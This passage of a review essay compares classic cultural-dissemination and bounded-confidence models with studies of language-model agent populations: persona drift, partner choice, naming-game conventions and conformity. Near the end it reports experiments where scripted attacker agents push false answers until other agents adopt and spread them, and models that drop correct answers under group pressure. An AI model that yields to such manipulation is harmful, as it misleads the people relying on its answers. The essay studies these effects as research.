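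Diversity fell after one round of interaction with all six backbones tested, one from each model family, by an average of 1.27 points. Alignment generally rose, but by less. Over five rounds, some groups, such as the one built on Claude Opus 4.7, stayed at their first-round level. Many others kept losing diversity, with some fluctuation. No group returned to its starting level.

A loss of 1.27 points is about 4% of the average starting score of 28.8. Even the best group started eight points below the human reference, so most of the shortfall in diversity existed before the agents saw each other's answers.

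The cause of the loss is less clear. If each agent had copied a randomly chosen agent's answer on about a fifth of the questions, average diversity would have fallen by about the same amount. But copying from other nationalities should usually move an agent away from its own country's answers, and alignment with those answers rose slightly. Copying at a constant rate would also have kept reducing diversity, to an average of about 23 after five rounds, whereas some groups stopped losing diversity after the first. The agents in those groups seem instead to make a limited adjustment to what they read, while their persona and backbone keep them close to their original answers.

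Exposure may also have made the answers less random. Random variation moves agents away from each other and from their countries' typical answers, so reducing it would lower diversity and raise alignment, as the experiment found. This would explain the entire loss of diversity only if the random component of the score fell from about 10 to about 5. Repeating the check with five Chinese personas while showing them other agents' answers would test this explanation.

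### Personas in conversation

Atif and colleagues tested whether agents express their assigned values in conversation. They selected about 1,200 respondents from eight cultural regions and turned each into a persona with an age, country, religion, education and occupation. They also rated each persona low, medium or high on two scales, based on the respondent's answers to ten questions. One scale runs from traditional values, such as religion and authority, to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as autonomy and tolerance. Each persona also received a random communication style, more or less persuasive and more or less open to other views.

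The personas then held about 4,000 conversations on 15 topics, such as water limits for farmers, AI in recruitment and the retirement age. The researchers paired agents from different cultural backgrounds. Each agent had about six conversations on average, each with about ten turns, and its prompt included summaries of its earlier conversations. They ran the simulation with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma-4-E4B, a small model with freely available weights.

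Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, rated the values each agent expressed on a five-point version of each scale, once for the first two conversations and once for the agent's whole history. An agent assigned traditional values had to lean clearly towards them to meet the strict standard, but a balanced position was enough to meet the lenient one. The researchers counted an agent as having drifted if its overall position differed from its position in the first two conversations.

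| Backbone | Expressed assigned values at the start (strict / lenient) | Drifted later (strict / lenient) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% / 52.5% | 1.9% / 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% / 47.5% | 3.9% / 1.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 32.1% / 37.1% | 6.4% / 2.4% |

Agents here thus fail to take on a persona's values far more often than they lose them later. Protecting agents from each other's influence could reduce drift, but it can't preserve values that an agent never expressed.

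The personas' communication style was the strongest and most consistent predictor of whether agents failed to express their assigned values. For agents with a persuasive style, the odds of failure were three to five times as high, depending on the underlying language model. Atif and colleagues suggest that a model told to persuade produces generally effective arguments, which compete with the assigned values.

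Detailed personas may also be part of the problem. When the researchers removed the demographic details and left only the values, the strict success rate rose to 71% for GPT-4o, 68.3% for Gemini and 39% for Gemma. However, this test used only 82 personas, spread evenly over all combinations of values, while the full sample followed the survey. Personas with balanced values were the hardest to express, so some of the improvement may come from the different mix. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni, 2026), which used American respondents to the World Values Survey, found that personas with several attributes brought no clear overall improvement and often made the answers less accurate.

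The low drift rates are uncertain, partly because the whole history includes the first two conversations, which make up about a third of it for an average agent. The judge also rated the first two conversations and the whole history in a single response, which may have made the two ratings more alike. Finally, the prompt for every turn repeated the persona and told the agent that values are "deeply ingrained" and change only with time and repeated engagement, so the low drift is partly a result of the agents' instructions.

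Agents that receive their persona only once may keep to it less closely. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites experiments in which models departed significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. This may be because the original prompt loses influence as the conversation grows.

The judge is another source of error. On 40 conversations, its agreement with two human annotators was 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It agreed better with one annotator (0.67) than with the other (0.35). Agreement between a second model, GPT-5.2, and the humans was only 0.10. *STONIC* (2026), a study of how to measure models' values, also reports that the value assigned to a text changes with the scorer. Atif and colleagues therefore treat their percentages as approximate, but the gap between early failure and later drift is large and appears with all three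 backbone models.

The agents' final values also differed from those of the survey respondents. At the start, 10.3% of personas combined traditional with survival values. At the end, the judge classified 18.4% of GPT-4o agents, 37.2% of Gemini agents and 39.2% of Gemma agents this way. The share with balanced values on both scales fell from 19.8% to 13.0% for GPT-4o, 7.7% for Gemini and 6.6% for Gemma. Some rare combinations, such as secular-rational with survival values, became more common, so the agents did not all move toward the same values.

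Drift during the conversations can't explain most of this shift. With Gemma, the group with traditional and survival values grew by almost 29 percentage points, but only 6.4% of agents drifted, so most of the agents added to the group must have expressed these values from the beginning. The topics may have contributed, because even a persona with balanced values has a reason to talk about economic security when discussing unemployment benefits or crop prices.

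### Do the studies conflict?

The two studies differ in what the agents saw, what the researchers measured and how long the agents interacted.

| | *Beyond Alignment* | Atif and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What an agent saw | Four other agents' answers to the same question | One partner's arguments, plus summaries of its own earlier conversations |
| Instruction about influence | It may consider the answers | Values are deeply ingrained |
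| What was measured | Distance between agents' answers to 223 questions | A judge's rating of each agent on two five-point scales |
| Length | Up to five rounds | About six conversations of about ten turns |
| Change | Diversity fell by 1.27 points after one round | 1.9–6.4% of agents drifted (strict) |

The studies measure change differently, so their results neither contradict nor confirm each other. If all agents move 4% closer together, diversity falls by about as much as in *Beyond Alignment*, but hardly any agent moves far enough to change its position on a five-point scale. A few agents could also change position without making the group less diverse, if they move away from the others. To find out whether arguments have more influence than bare answers, researchers would have to show both to the same agents and give them the same survey before and afterwards.

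The studies agree that much of the intended variety is missing before the agents influence each other. In Axelrod's terms, such agents start with a high overlap, as if q, the number of possible answers to each question, were lower than it is on paper. A low q favours a monoculture. We can't calculate the exact overlap from the diversity score. If every question had four options, a score of 28.8 could mean that two agents agree on only 25% of questions and differ by one step on the rest, or that they agree on 92% and are at opposite extremes on the others. Either way, they share many answers, so under Axelrod's rule they could influence each other from the start.

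The correlations between answers may have the opposite effect. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave models the profiles of American survey respondents. The simulated answers on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as those of real people, and party affiliation explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation. When a persona's party predicts most of its answers, the effective number of features is small, so two groups are more likely to have nothing in common. A population of agents can therefore vary less than people do on each question and still be more sharply divided into camps.

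For this reason, a single diversity score can't predict how many cultures will survive. The average distance could not predict this in simulations by Valori and colleagues either. When the simulations started from real survey answers, each group of people who could influence one another, directly or through others, usually ended as one culture. With shuffled answers, such groups often merged. Counting these groups at the start would predict the outcome better than the average distance, provided we know how different two agents can be and still influence each other.

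### What survey answers miss

An agent's answers to a survey may not match what it does. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models' answers to a standard values questionnaire with their choices in 3,000 situations based on requests for advice on Reddit, where the options represented different values. The values that models reported correlated only weakly with those they acted on (about 0.3), and the same was true of people (0.4). Two agents with different survey answers may therefore make the same decisions.

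The ten models' choices were nearly identical. The correlation between any two models' value profiles in these situations was at least 0.99, while for pairs of people it ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. The human range is wider partly because each person answered about 110 questions and most models answered tens of thousands, so chance affected the human profiles far more. The average human profile had a correlation of 0.99 with the models' average. The models had no personas in this comparison, so it shows how similar they are by default, not how much a persona can change them. When researchers told models to act as someone with a particular value, four models chose the matching action less often than when they only had to identify it, by at most 6.6 percentage points.

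Using one agent to represent an entire country also leaves out the diversity of values within that country. *Worldwide divergence of values*, a study of human survey data, measures differences between countries separately from differences within them. *Beyond Alignment* covers only differences between countries, because it represents each country by its most common answer, whether nearly everyone gives that answer or opinion is almost evenly split.

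In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) asked models to answer as individual respondents from twelve countries and compared the spread of their answers with the spread among real people in the same country. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B had 1.22 times the human spread. After training to follow instructions, it had 0.59 times the human spread, with almost no gain in accuracy. The most accurate model, which Ziaei had also trained on survey answers, kept half of the human spread overall, but 70–87% for Western countries and only 11% for Nigeria. A group with one agent answering as a Nigerian and another as a New Zealander could look diverse even if a thousand agents answering as Nigerians would give almost the same answers.

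Making answers more random increases the measured spread, but the differences may not last. Bang and colleagues tested common ways of making simulated respondents more varied, such as raising the randomness of the model's choices or asking it to avoid stereotypes. With one underlying model, the resulting respondents were only 33–59% as consistent as people who answered the same questions twice, ten days apart. Some of the diversity in a single survey of such respondents is therefore noise.

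Surveys also leave out the reasons behind an answer and the way an agent expresses it. Two agents may both support a higher retirement age, one to protect public finances and the other because it values work. They would get the same score on that question but might disagree about what to do next. Differences in wording, on the other hand, can make agents' views seem more diverse than they are. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, points out that texts with a varied vocabulary can all have much the same meaning, and argues that diversity is meaningful only once we decide which differences matter. Atif and colleagues found that style and content can vary separately. Agents on GPT-4o all used much the same mix of agreement, questions and opinions, varying less than people in a comparable set of human discussions, but the content of what the agents said varied more.

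## Contact between unlike agents

In Axelrod's model, several cultures can last only because agents with nothing in common never influence each other. Axtell and colleagues stress that the chance of such agents interacting must be "literally zero". A very small chance delays convergence but doesn't prevent it.

Suppose two agents with five features have nothing in common, and we change the rule so that such agents still interact once in every 1,000 meetings on average. If they meet only each other, the first copy takes about 1,000 meetings. It raises their overlap to 0.2, so the second copy takes about five more, and the agents become identical about ten meetings after the first copy. On a full grid, the agent that copied the new trait may lose it again by copying from neighbours on its own side of the cultural boundary. But neighbours with different cultures can now always influence each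 other, however little they share. A monoculture is therefore the only arrangement in which nothing can change, and every run on a finite grid eventually ends in one.

The same reasoning applies if similarity has no effect at all. *Thinking is Social* (Kennedy, 1998) extended Axelrod's model to strings of symbols that can be better or worse by some criterion, so that agents could solve problems by copying their neighbours. Lecture slides from IFISC, a Spanish institute for the physics of complex systems, cite Kennedy for the result that the population always becomes uniform without the similarity rule. Noise can also allow contact across a closed boundary, because a random change can give two agents a trait in common.

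### Larger neighbourhoods, movement and random pairing

With wider contact, agents that share no traits still cannot interact, but each agent has more chances to find another that shares a trait with it. In the article reprinted in *The Complexity of Cooperation*, Axelrod reports that the number of final regions falls as the range of interaction grows.

One probable reason is that agents with more neighbours are less likely to start with nothing in common with any of them. For F = 5 and q = 15, an agent with four neighbours has a 25% chance of starting this way, as calculated earlier. With eight neighbours the chance falls to 6%, and with twelve to less than 2%. A longer range also brings more regions into contact, and to survive, each region must differ on every feature from all the regions it is in contact with.

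Axtell and colleagues tested wider contact in two experiments with Sugarscape, their larger simulation program. In the first, they placed 100 agents at random on a 50-by-50 grid with a "sugar mountain" in the middle. Each agent looked between five and ten cells in each direction, moved to the cell with the most sugar (the nearest one if several tied), and then interacted with a neighbour under Axelrod's rule. In the second, which they called a "soup", the program ignored location and paired agents at random. They ran each experiment ten times for each number of traits.

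| Mean number of final cultures (F = 5, 100 agents) | q = 15 | q = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed positions (Axelrod's program) | 20.0 ± 10.1 | – |
| Moving agents | 1.1 ± 0.3 | 2.2 ± 1.2 |
| Random pairing | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Besides changing movement, the first experiment spread the agents thinly, so an agent could have anywhere from zero to four neighbours. It also used a stricter stopping rule, because agents that are far apart now may meet later. A run ended only when every pair in the population was identical or had no traits in common. At most q cultures can survive under this rule, since each needs its own trait on every feature. With fixed positions, regions that do not touch can share traits, so there can be more than q regions. But a limit of 15 cultures cannot explain the fall to 1.1.

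Contact made a large difference at q = 30, where 84% of pairs start with nothing in common. On a large grid, so little overlap would probably keep the population divided, because the threshold for F = 5 is about q = 26 by the earlier estimate. With random pairing, however, each agent can meet all 99 others and initially shares something with about 15 of them on average. Seven of the ten runs ended in a monoculture, two in two cultures and one in three.

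More mixing also made convergence start later. On a fixed grid, neighbours meet repeatedly, so small groups soon agree. Mobile agents often separate before they become alike. Under random pairing, rapid convergence started even later. A well-mixed population can therefore look more varied than a fixed one for some time, although it will end up more uniform.

### Gradual influence and fixed thresholds

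In Axelrod's model, the chance that two agents interact falls gradually as they become less alike, and reaches zero only when they have nothing in common. With five features (F = 5), two agents who agree on only one still interact in one meeting out of five. Some writers call this a bounded confidence model, but the label fits badly because bounded confidence models have a fixed threshold beyond which influence stops.

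The two best-known bounded confidence models describe an agent's opinion as a number x between 0 and 1, with a threshold ε. In the model of Guillaume Deffuant, Gérard Weisbuch and colleagues, two random agents i and j meet. If |x_i − x_j| < ε, both move towards each other:

x_i ← x_i + μ(x_j − x_i) and x_j ← x_j + μ(x_i − x_j).

Both formulas use the opinions from before the meeting. The number μ, which is at most 0.5, determines how far the agents move. At 0.5, both end up at the midpoint between their earlier opinions.

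In the model of Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause, all agents change at the same time. Each adopts the average of all opinions within its threshold, including its own:

x_i(t + 1) = (1/n_i) × Σ x_j(t), summed over the n_i agents with |x_i(t) − x_j(t)| ≤ ε.

Suppose four agents hold opinions 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, and the threshold is 0.25. Under the Hegselmann–Krause rule, the first agent averages 0.1 and 0.3, the second averages 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and the third averages 0.3 and 0.5, so their new opinions are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. These are all within 0.25 of each other, so all three agents move to 0.3 in the next round. The fourth agent stays at 0.9, and the population ends in two groups.

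Under the Deffuant–Weisbuch rule with μ = 0.5, the same agents end in three groups. If the agents at 0.1 and 0.3 meet first, both move to 0.2 and are then too far from the agent at 0.5 to interact with it. If the agents at 0.3 and 0.5 meet first, both move to 0.4 and are too far from the agent at 0.1. Copying had the same side effect in the worked example of Axelrod's model, where an agent that became more like one neighbour lost its only link to another.

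When each agent has only one opinion, two agents at opposite extremes can't influence each other directly unless the threshold covers the whole scale. In Axelrod's model, agreement on other features can make influence possible. Two agents who disagree completely about immigration may still influence each other on it because they agree about religion and work.

### Adding a threshold to Axelrod's model

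*Effects of noise and confidence thresholds in nominal and metric Axelrod dynamics* (De Sanctis and Galla, 2009) combines the two ideas. Neighbours can interact only if they agree on more than ϑ features. Above this threshold, the probability of interaction still equals the overlap. Axelrod's original model is the case ϑ = 0. With F = 5 and ϑ = 2, agents who agree on one or two features never interact, while those who agree on three do so with probability 0.6.

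A threshold can sharply reduce the number of pairs that can interact. With F = 10 and q = 10, 65% of random pairs agree on at least one feature, but only 7% agree on more than two. In De Sanctis and Galla's simulations of 400 agents, raising the threshold ϑ lowered the critical value of q above which the population stays divided, but did not change the outcomes on either side of that value.

Populations settled faster when agents at or below the threshold were also allowed to interact, with a small probability δ. This chance of interaction makes a permanent division impossible in a finite population.

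In the original model, the share of neighbours who can interact at the start predicts the outcome for different numbers of features. With thresholds, this share is no longer enough to predict the outcome, because the results appeared to follow a different curve for each value of ϑ that De Sanctis and Galla tested. They could not determine whether the number or the proportion of shared features matters. This makes it hard to apply a threshold to AI agents, because researchers choose how many questions a survey has. If an agent listens only to others who agree with it on at least 20 questions, it is unclear whether this is the same threshold in a survey of 50 questions as in one of 223.

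Lanchier (2010), in *Opinion dynamics with confidence threshold*, studied a simpler model as an alternative to Axelrod's. Each agent has one opinion between 0 and 1 and copies a neighbour's opinion if their opinions differ by less than ε. The model's simplicity makes proofs possible. If ε is above 0.5 and opinions are evenly spread at the start, the probability that everyone ends up with the same opinion is at least 2ε − 1 on any connected network.

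With ε = 0.75, this probability is at least 50%. Agents with opinions between 0.25 and 0.75, whom Lanchier calls centrists, are then close enough in opinion to interact with any neighbour. When a centrist and an extremist interact, each is equally likely to copy the other, so the expected number of centrists never changes. The population can't settle while a centrist and an extremist are neighbours, so one kind must eventually disappear. The chance that only centrists remain therefore equals their average share at the start, 50%. If only centrists remain, they copy each other until they all agree.

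For smaller thresholds, the outcome depends more on who is in contact. If everyone can interact with everyone, at most 1/ε opinions (rounded up) can survive, or four when the threshold ε is 0.25. A square grid has no such limit, because its agents could alternate in a chessboard pattern between opinions near 0 and opinions near 1, all slightly different. Such arrangements are very unlikely to arise by chance, and in Lanchier's simulations with fairly large thresholds, most opinions disappeared. On a line with a small enough threshold, however, nearly all opinions survive.

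### What could keep AI agents apart

Language models have no equivalent of Axelrod's rule that agents with zero overlap cannot influence each other. A model's output depends on all the text in its context, so a message from an agent with completely different values can still affect its answer. Finding out how often such contact changes agents' views requires experiments. Complete disagreement is also unlikely, since agents with different personas give many of the same answers from the start. Lasting separation would therefore have to come from how developers connect agents, from agents that refuse to be persuaded, or from the agents' own choice of partners.

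Only the first of these can easily reduce the chance of influence to exactly zero. A developer decides which messages enter an agent's context, and can divide agents into groups that never read each other. The developer must also close indirect routes, because text can still pass between the groups if one agent reads both and writes summaries for them, or if both can edit the same file.

Refusal is less reliable, because an agent instructed to keep its values may do so most of the time and still make exceptions. In the conversations studied by Atif and colleagues, a few agents seemed to drift even though their prompts described their values as deeply ingrained. As with the one-in-1,000 chance above, rare exceptions can add up over many messages if an agent keeps the new answer instead of returning to the one its persona and backbone make more likely.

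### How language-model agents choose partners

Agents that choose whom to read may separate themselves. In *Network Formation and Dynamics Among Multi-LLMs*, Papachristou and Yuan (2024) gave each of 50 agents a random hobby, favourite colour and location in the United States, then asked each agent to choose up to five others to connect with. They measured the result with the assortativity coefficient, which is 1 if all links join agents with the same attribute, 0 if attributes play no role, and negative if links mostly join unlike agents.

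The coefficient was positive for every model they tested. Favourite colour mattered about as much as hobby, while a lucky number, which they added in another test, mattered less. Agents may therefore group themselves by whatever their profiles show, including traits unrelated to values.

Papachristou and Yuan then used profiles from real networks and let agents choose among 5 or 15 candidates. In a network of Facebook friends at the California Institute of Technology, agents were more likely to choose similar candidates with all five models. An increase of one standard deviation in similarity multiplied the odds of being chosen by about 1.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 7 for GPT-4 and 11 for Llama 3 70B. Agents also preferred similar partners in a telephone network. In a company network, the same increase lowered the odds by 30% to 91%, depending on the model, because agents in the role of employees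 often chose managers.

The preference for similar partners therefore depends on the setting. When AI agents work together, the task often requires different roles. An agent that writes code needs one that tests it, and the two may have different instructions and priorities. If agents choose partners by role, unlike agents will be in regular contact.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *Homophily-induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, compared how different attributes affect which agents connect. They started with four connected agents and added more until the network had 350. Each new agent was shown 50 random members of the network and chose three to connect to. For each member, it saw the number of connections and one attribute, such as gender, age or political orientation. They repeated every experiment 30 times with four models: GPT-4o Mini, Gemini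 1.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout.

When agents saw only how many connections each member had, they mostly chose the members with the most. Once they also saw an attribute, they favoured members who shared it. Political orientation had the strongest effect, and gender and education the weakest. GPT-4o Mini's coefficients were close to 1 for almost every attribute, while Gemini 1.5 Flash had the lowest average coefficient, and gender had little effect on its choices.

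These figures probably overstate how strongly agents would separate in practice. The prompt gave the agent almost no information besides its own attribute, which makes a choice based on that attribute more likely. An agent that could read the members' messages might care more about what the members know. All four models are also old, and newer ones may choose differently.

Even strong homophily could not disconnect the two groups, because the first four members, two from each category, were all linked and every later member joined the existing network. With groups of equal size, a homophily coefficient of 0.9 means that 5% of links cross between them, or about 50 in a network of about 1,040 links. Under Axelrod's original rule, influence can pass through any of these links if the two agents share at least one trait. Homophily in the choice of partners would then slow convergence between the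 groups but not rule it out.

Agents also prefer similar partners when nobody gives them a list of attributes. Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, analysed about 7 million posts by 32,000 agents on Chirper.ai, a social network whose users are all language-model agents. Each agent remembers its past actions and chooses its next one, such as posting, searching, replying or following another agent. Agents were 1.91 times as likely to follow similar agents as expected if similarity did not matter. The study measured similarity at the time of the connection, so the agents' later influence on each other can't explain this result.

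Connected agents then became more alike, with their measured similarity rising about sixfold over a year. The same happened among 4,805 agents that had started without a personality description. Hashemi and Macy consider this consistent with social influence, but it could also happen if all agents on the platform were changing in the same way. There may have been such a general trend, since they found that the agents' posts became easier to distinguish from human ones over time. A comparison with unconnected agents over the same period would help separate the two explanations. The measure compares the content of posts, so two agents that both write about cats count as similar even if their values differ.

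Agents may also choose partners for the quality of their work. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) describes agents that exchange information, judge how useful each other's outputs are, and decide whether to create or strengthen a connection. The agents were not instructed to form a particular kind of network, but those that already had many connections tended to attract more. True evidence spread when an agent's prominence in the network matched its capability, while a mismatch amplified false statements. If usefulness matters more than similarity, agents with very different values may all read the outputs of the same few popular agents, and can then influence each other indirectly.

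### Network shape and memory

Contact between unlike agents doesn't always produce quick agreement. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) tested whether groups of 16 agents would settle on a shared convention. In each round, the program picked two connected agents, and each chose one of ten letters without knowing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Before choosing, an agent saw the results of its last 2, 5 or 10 interactions. All agents ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which showed no clear bias toward any letter when it had no memory.

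Every agent had three neighbours, but the eight networks differed in shape. In four, which the researchers call decentralized, few of an agent's neighbours were connected to each other, and any agent could reach any other in a few steps. The other four, which they call centralized, had tighter clusters, longer paths between agents, or both. The researchers completed 18 runs of 1,600 rounds for each combination of network and memory, or 432 runs in total.

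After about 200 rounds, or 25 interactions per agent, the median run had three or fewer conventions left. Most runs still had more than one at this early stage. More conventions survived in centralized networks than in decentralized ones, and longer memory increased the number in both.

At the end of the runs, agents usually matched their partners even when the group as a whole still had several conventions.

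| Share of matching choices in the last 50 rounds | Decentralized | Centralized |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of 2 interactions | 99.6% | 94.2% |
| Memory of 5 interactions | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| Memory of 10 interactions | 85.2% | 89.1% |

Longer memory slowed settling in decentralized networks and sped it up in centralized ones. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert counted a run as settled once its number of conventions stayed close to its final level, even if more than one convention remained. When memory rose from 2 to 10 interactions, the average settling time rose from 419 to 615 rounds in decentralized networks and fell from 926 to 190 in centralized ones. Agents with long memories soon agreed with others in their cluster and then kept that convention, while other clusters settled on different ones.

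The agents' choices help to explain why memory preserved variety. They fitted well with fictitious play, a rule by which an agent chooses the letter its partners have used most often in the interactions it remembers. Suppose an agent has two neighbours that always choose M and one that always chooses Q. If it follows the rule exactly and breaks ties at random, it chooses Q 33% of the time with a memory of 2, 21% with a memory of 5 and 14% with a memory of 10. With a longer memory, a few meetings with the third neighbour are less likely to outweigh those with the other two. Agents that connect different clusters often face conflicting evidence like this, and they matched their partners less often than others in the same network.

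This way of preserving variety differs from Axelrod's. A letter is a single feature, and with F = 1 two agents in Axelrod's model are either identical or have nothing in common, so no agent would ever change its letter. In the experiment, agents with different letters kept meeting and could influence each other. Several conventions survived because agents weighed one neighbour's choice against those of the others, whereas an agent in Axelrod's model copies from one neighbour regardless of the rest. This variety may be less permanent, since 1,600 rounds give each agent only about 200 interactions. The count may also include stray choices, because it covers every letter that any agent used in the final 50 rounds.

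The researchers checked whether other models would make the same choices by showing them 240 of the situations from the experiment. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same letter as Gemini in 95.4% of them, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 94.2%. This suggests that the individual decisions are not specific to Gemini, but small differences could still add up over a full run.

The results are harder to apply to values, because the letters had no meaning and agents earned points only by matching. Agents that discuss the retirement age gain nothing by agreeing unless their task rewards it, and their backbone and persona may make one answer more likely from the start. This bias could make them slower to adopt a neighbour's answer. It could also lead separate clusters that share a backbone to settle on the same answer without any contact.

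## Whether language models adopt what other agents say

Under Axelrod's rule, every interaction between agents that differ leaves them with one more trait in common. In laboratory experiments, language-model agents often switch to another agent's answer, sometimes after a single message. But on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, researchers compared what agents wrote before and after commenting on another agent's post and found hardly any change.

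### A game that rewards agreement

Copying is clearest in the naming game, in which agents try to agree on a name without a leader. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested three of Meta's Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using populations of 24 agents that all ran the same model. As in Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's experiment, two agents at a time each chose one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice, and both gained 100 points if the letters matched or lost 50 if they did not. But here the program drew each pair at random from the whole population. Before choosing, an agent saw the letters in random order and a record of both players' choices in its last five interactions.

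The prompt didn't mention a population, and no reward depended on the whole group agreeing. Even so, with three of the four models, all agents were using the same letter after about 15 rounds. The oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Agents also settled on a single convention in populations of up to 200 and with lists of up to 26 letters. On Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's fixed networks, several conventions often survived, so random pairing probably helped the agents here reach a single one.

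In a version of the naming game with only two letters, Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents kept their letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch. This is almost as reliable as copying in Axelrod's model, but it doesn't make the two agents more alike. If one plays Q and the other M, both usually switch, so they would mismatch again if they met on the next turn. Axelrod's rule avoids this because only one agent changes. In the naming game, agreement has to come from meeting other agents and weighing several remembered results.

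Which letter wins is only partly a matter of chance, and testing agents one at a time may not reveal which letter a group will favour. Llama 3.1 agents without any memory chose M 50.8% of the time, which over 10,000 trials is indistinguishable from an even split. By the third interaction, they chose it 56.3% of the time. Much of the increase came from agents that had failed twice. Agents that had played M against Q and then Q against M went back to M 84.8% of the time, while those with the reverse history went back to Q only 45.1% of the time. Agents then met M more often in successful rounds, which reinforced the preference for it. All four models developed a group preference between Q and M, although none had a significant preference at the start. In Axelrod's model, no trait has such an advantage.

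Ashery and colleagues also tested how many committed agents it takes to overturn a convention. They filled every agent's memory with successful uses of one letter, then added agents that always played the other. An experiment with people had put the tipping point at about 25% of the group. With language models it ranged from 2%, a single agent in a population of 48, to 67%, depending on the model and on whether the established letter was the group's favourite. Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the less favoured letter without any committed agents. For most models, the threshold is the smallest share that succeeded within 30 rounds, so a smaller group might still overturn the convention with more time.

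### Copying without a reward

Agents also copy when agreement earns them nothing. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer, and many people went along with the actors. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) adapted his experiment to six recent models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Each model filled the blank in ten sentences 100 times to show which words it preferred. It then chose from a short list of words, first alone and then after reading that up to ten other participants had all picked the word it chose less often.

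When ten participants agreed on a word that the model sometimes wrote unprompted, the share of its answers giving that word rose by 49 percentage points. The rise was 30 points for a word that the model had never written but that meant nearly the same as its most common answer, 24 points for one with a partly similar meaning, and zero for one with a very different meaning. Five participants had about as much effect as ten.

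This resembles Axelrod's homophily, but Axelrod's agents copy from those who agree with them on other features, and the trait they copy can differ from their own by any amount. In this experiment, the distance between two answers to the same question mattered, as in bounded confidence models. Agents in those models can move far from their original opinions in small steps, and Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest, without testing it, that a few agents could lead a model away from its own answer in this way. The zero may also have occurred simply because each sentence contained a clue to the missing word, which probably made a word with a very different meaning a worse answer.

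Models differ widely in how readily they adopt other agents' answers. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) had three scripted agents assert the same wrong answer to a factual question that the tested agent had just answered correctly. Qwen3.5-4B adopted the wrong answer 8% of the time, Gemma-4-E4B 25%, Qwen3.6-27B 39% and Llama-3.1-8B 90%. The transcript normally included the agent's own first answer. When Ni and Zou hid it, Qwen3.5-4B adopted the wrong answer 89% of the time. A language-model agent may therefore resist only while its earlier answer is visible in its context, whereas an agent in Axelrod's model always has its current trait.

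Repetition in a discussion can be just as effective. In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) had ten agents discuss a factual question for 16 rounds. In some discussions, one or three of the agents were attackers that kept asserting the same false answer. The others had no instructions about it, and each gave its own answer privately after every round. Without an attacker, 0.6% of the ordinary agents ended with the false answer. The share was 44.8% with one attacker and 60.5% with three, averaged over six models.

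Ordinary agents seemed to pass the false answer on. With three attackers, an agent's chance of adopting it in a given round was 9% if no other ordinary agent had done so, and 66% if five or more had. Some of this increase may reflect the questions, because agents are probably easier to mislead on some questions than on others. Getting an answer right beforehand offered little protection. On one set of questions, two models each got 85% right beforehand, but with three attackers one abandoned 25% of its correct answers and the other 80%.

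### Consensus and polarisation

Models can agree on a fact because they already know it or because they treat another agent's claim as evidence, so opinions are a harder test of whether they adopt what others say. In an early simulation, Chuang and colleagues (2024) found that networks of agents moved towards accurate beliefs and fragmented only when prompts gave them confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

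*Agent-based Modeling* (2026) cites two later simulations that also produced polarisation. In the one by Piao and colleagues, polarisation emerged in networks that thousands of agents formed themselves. In the one by Wang and colleagues, a recommendation algorithm selected whom each agent heard, and the agents reproduced observed polarisation more closely than bounded confidence models did. Contact was selective in both simulations, so the polarisation may be due as much to who heard whom as to how agents responded to arguments.

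Without such selection, debating agents can instead move towards agreement, as they did in simulations by Cau and colleagues that *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) describes. The cause was an asymmetry between acceptance and rejection, not sycophancy (excessive agreement with whoever is speaking). The agents were deliberately uniform and the simulation had no network structure, which also favours convergence in Axelrod's model.

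Influence can also bring agents closer without ever making them agree. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model of opinion change, each agent remains attached to its initial opinion:

x_i(t + 1) = λ × Σ w_ij x_j(t) + (1 − λ) × x_i(0).

The weights w_ij add up to 1 and describe how much agent i listens to each agent j. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is the agent's openness to influence. Suppose two agents start at 0 and 1, listen only to each other, and have λ = 0.5. They approach 1/3 and 2/3 and get no closer to each other than that.

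*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) cites an experiment by He and colleagues in which conversations between language models largely fitted this pattern. The pattern would explain why some groups answering the World Values Survey lost diversity in the first round but not afterwards. But *Hidden Anchors* finds that only some model families stay attached to their initial opinions. In others, support for the correct answer moved outside the range of the agents' starting positions, which could not happen if the agents were only averaging each other's opinions.

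### Little adaptation on Moltbook

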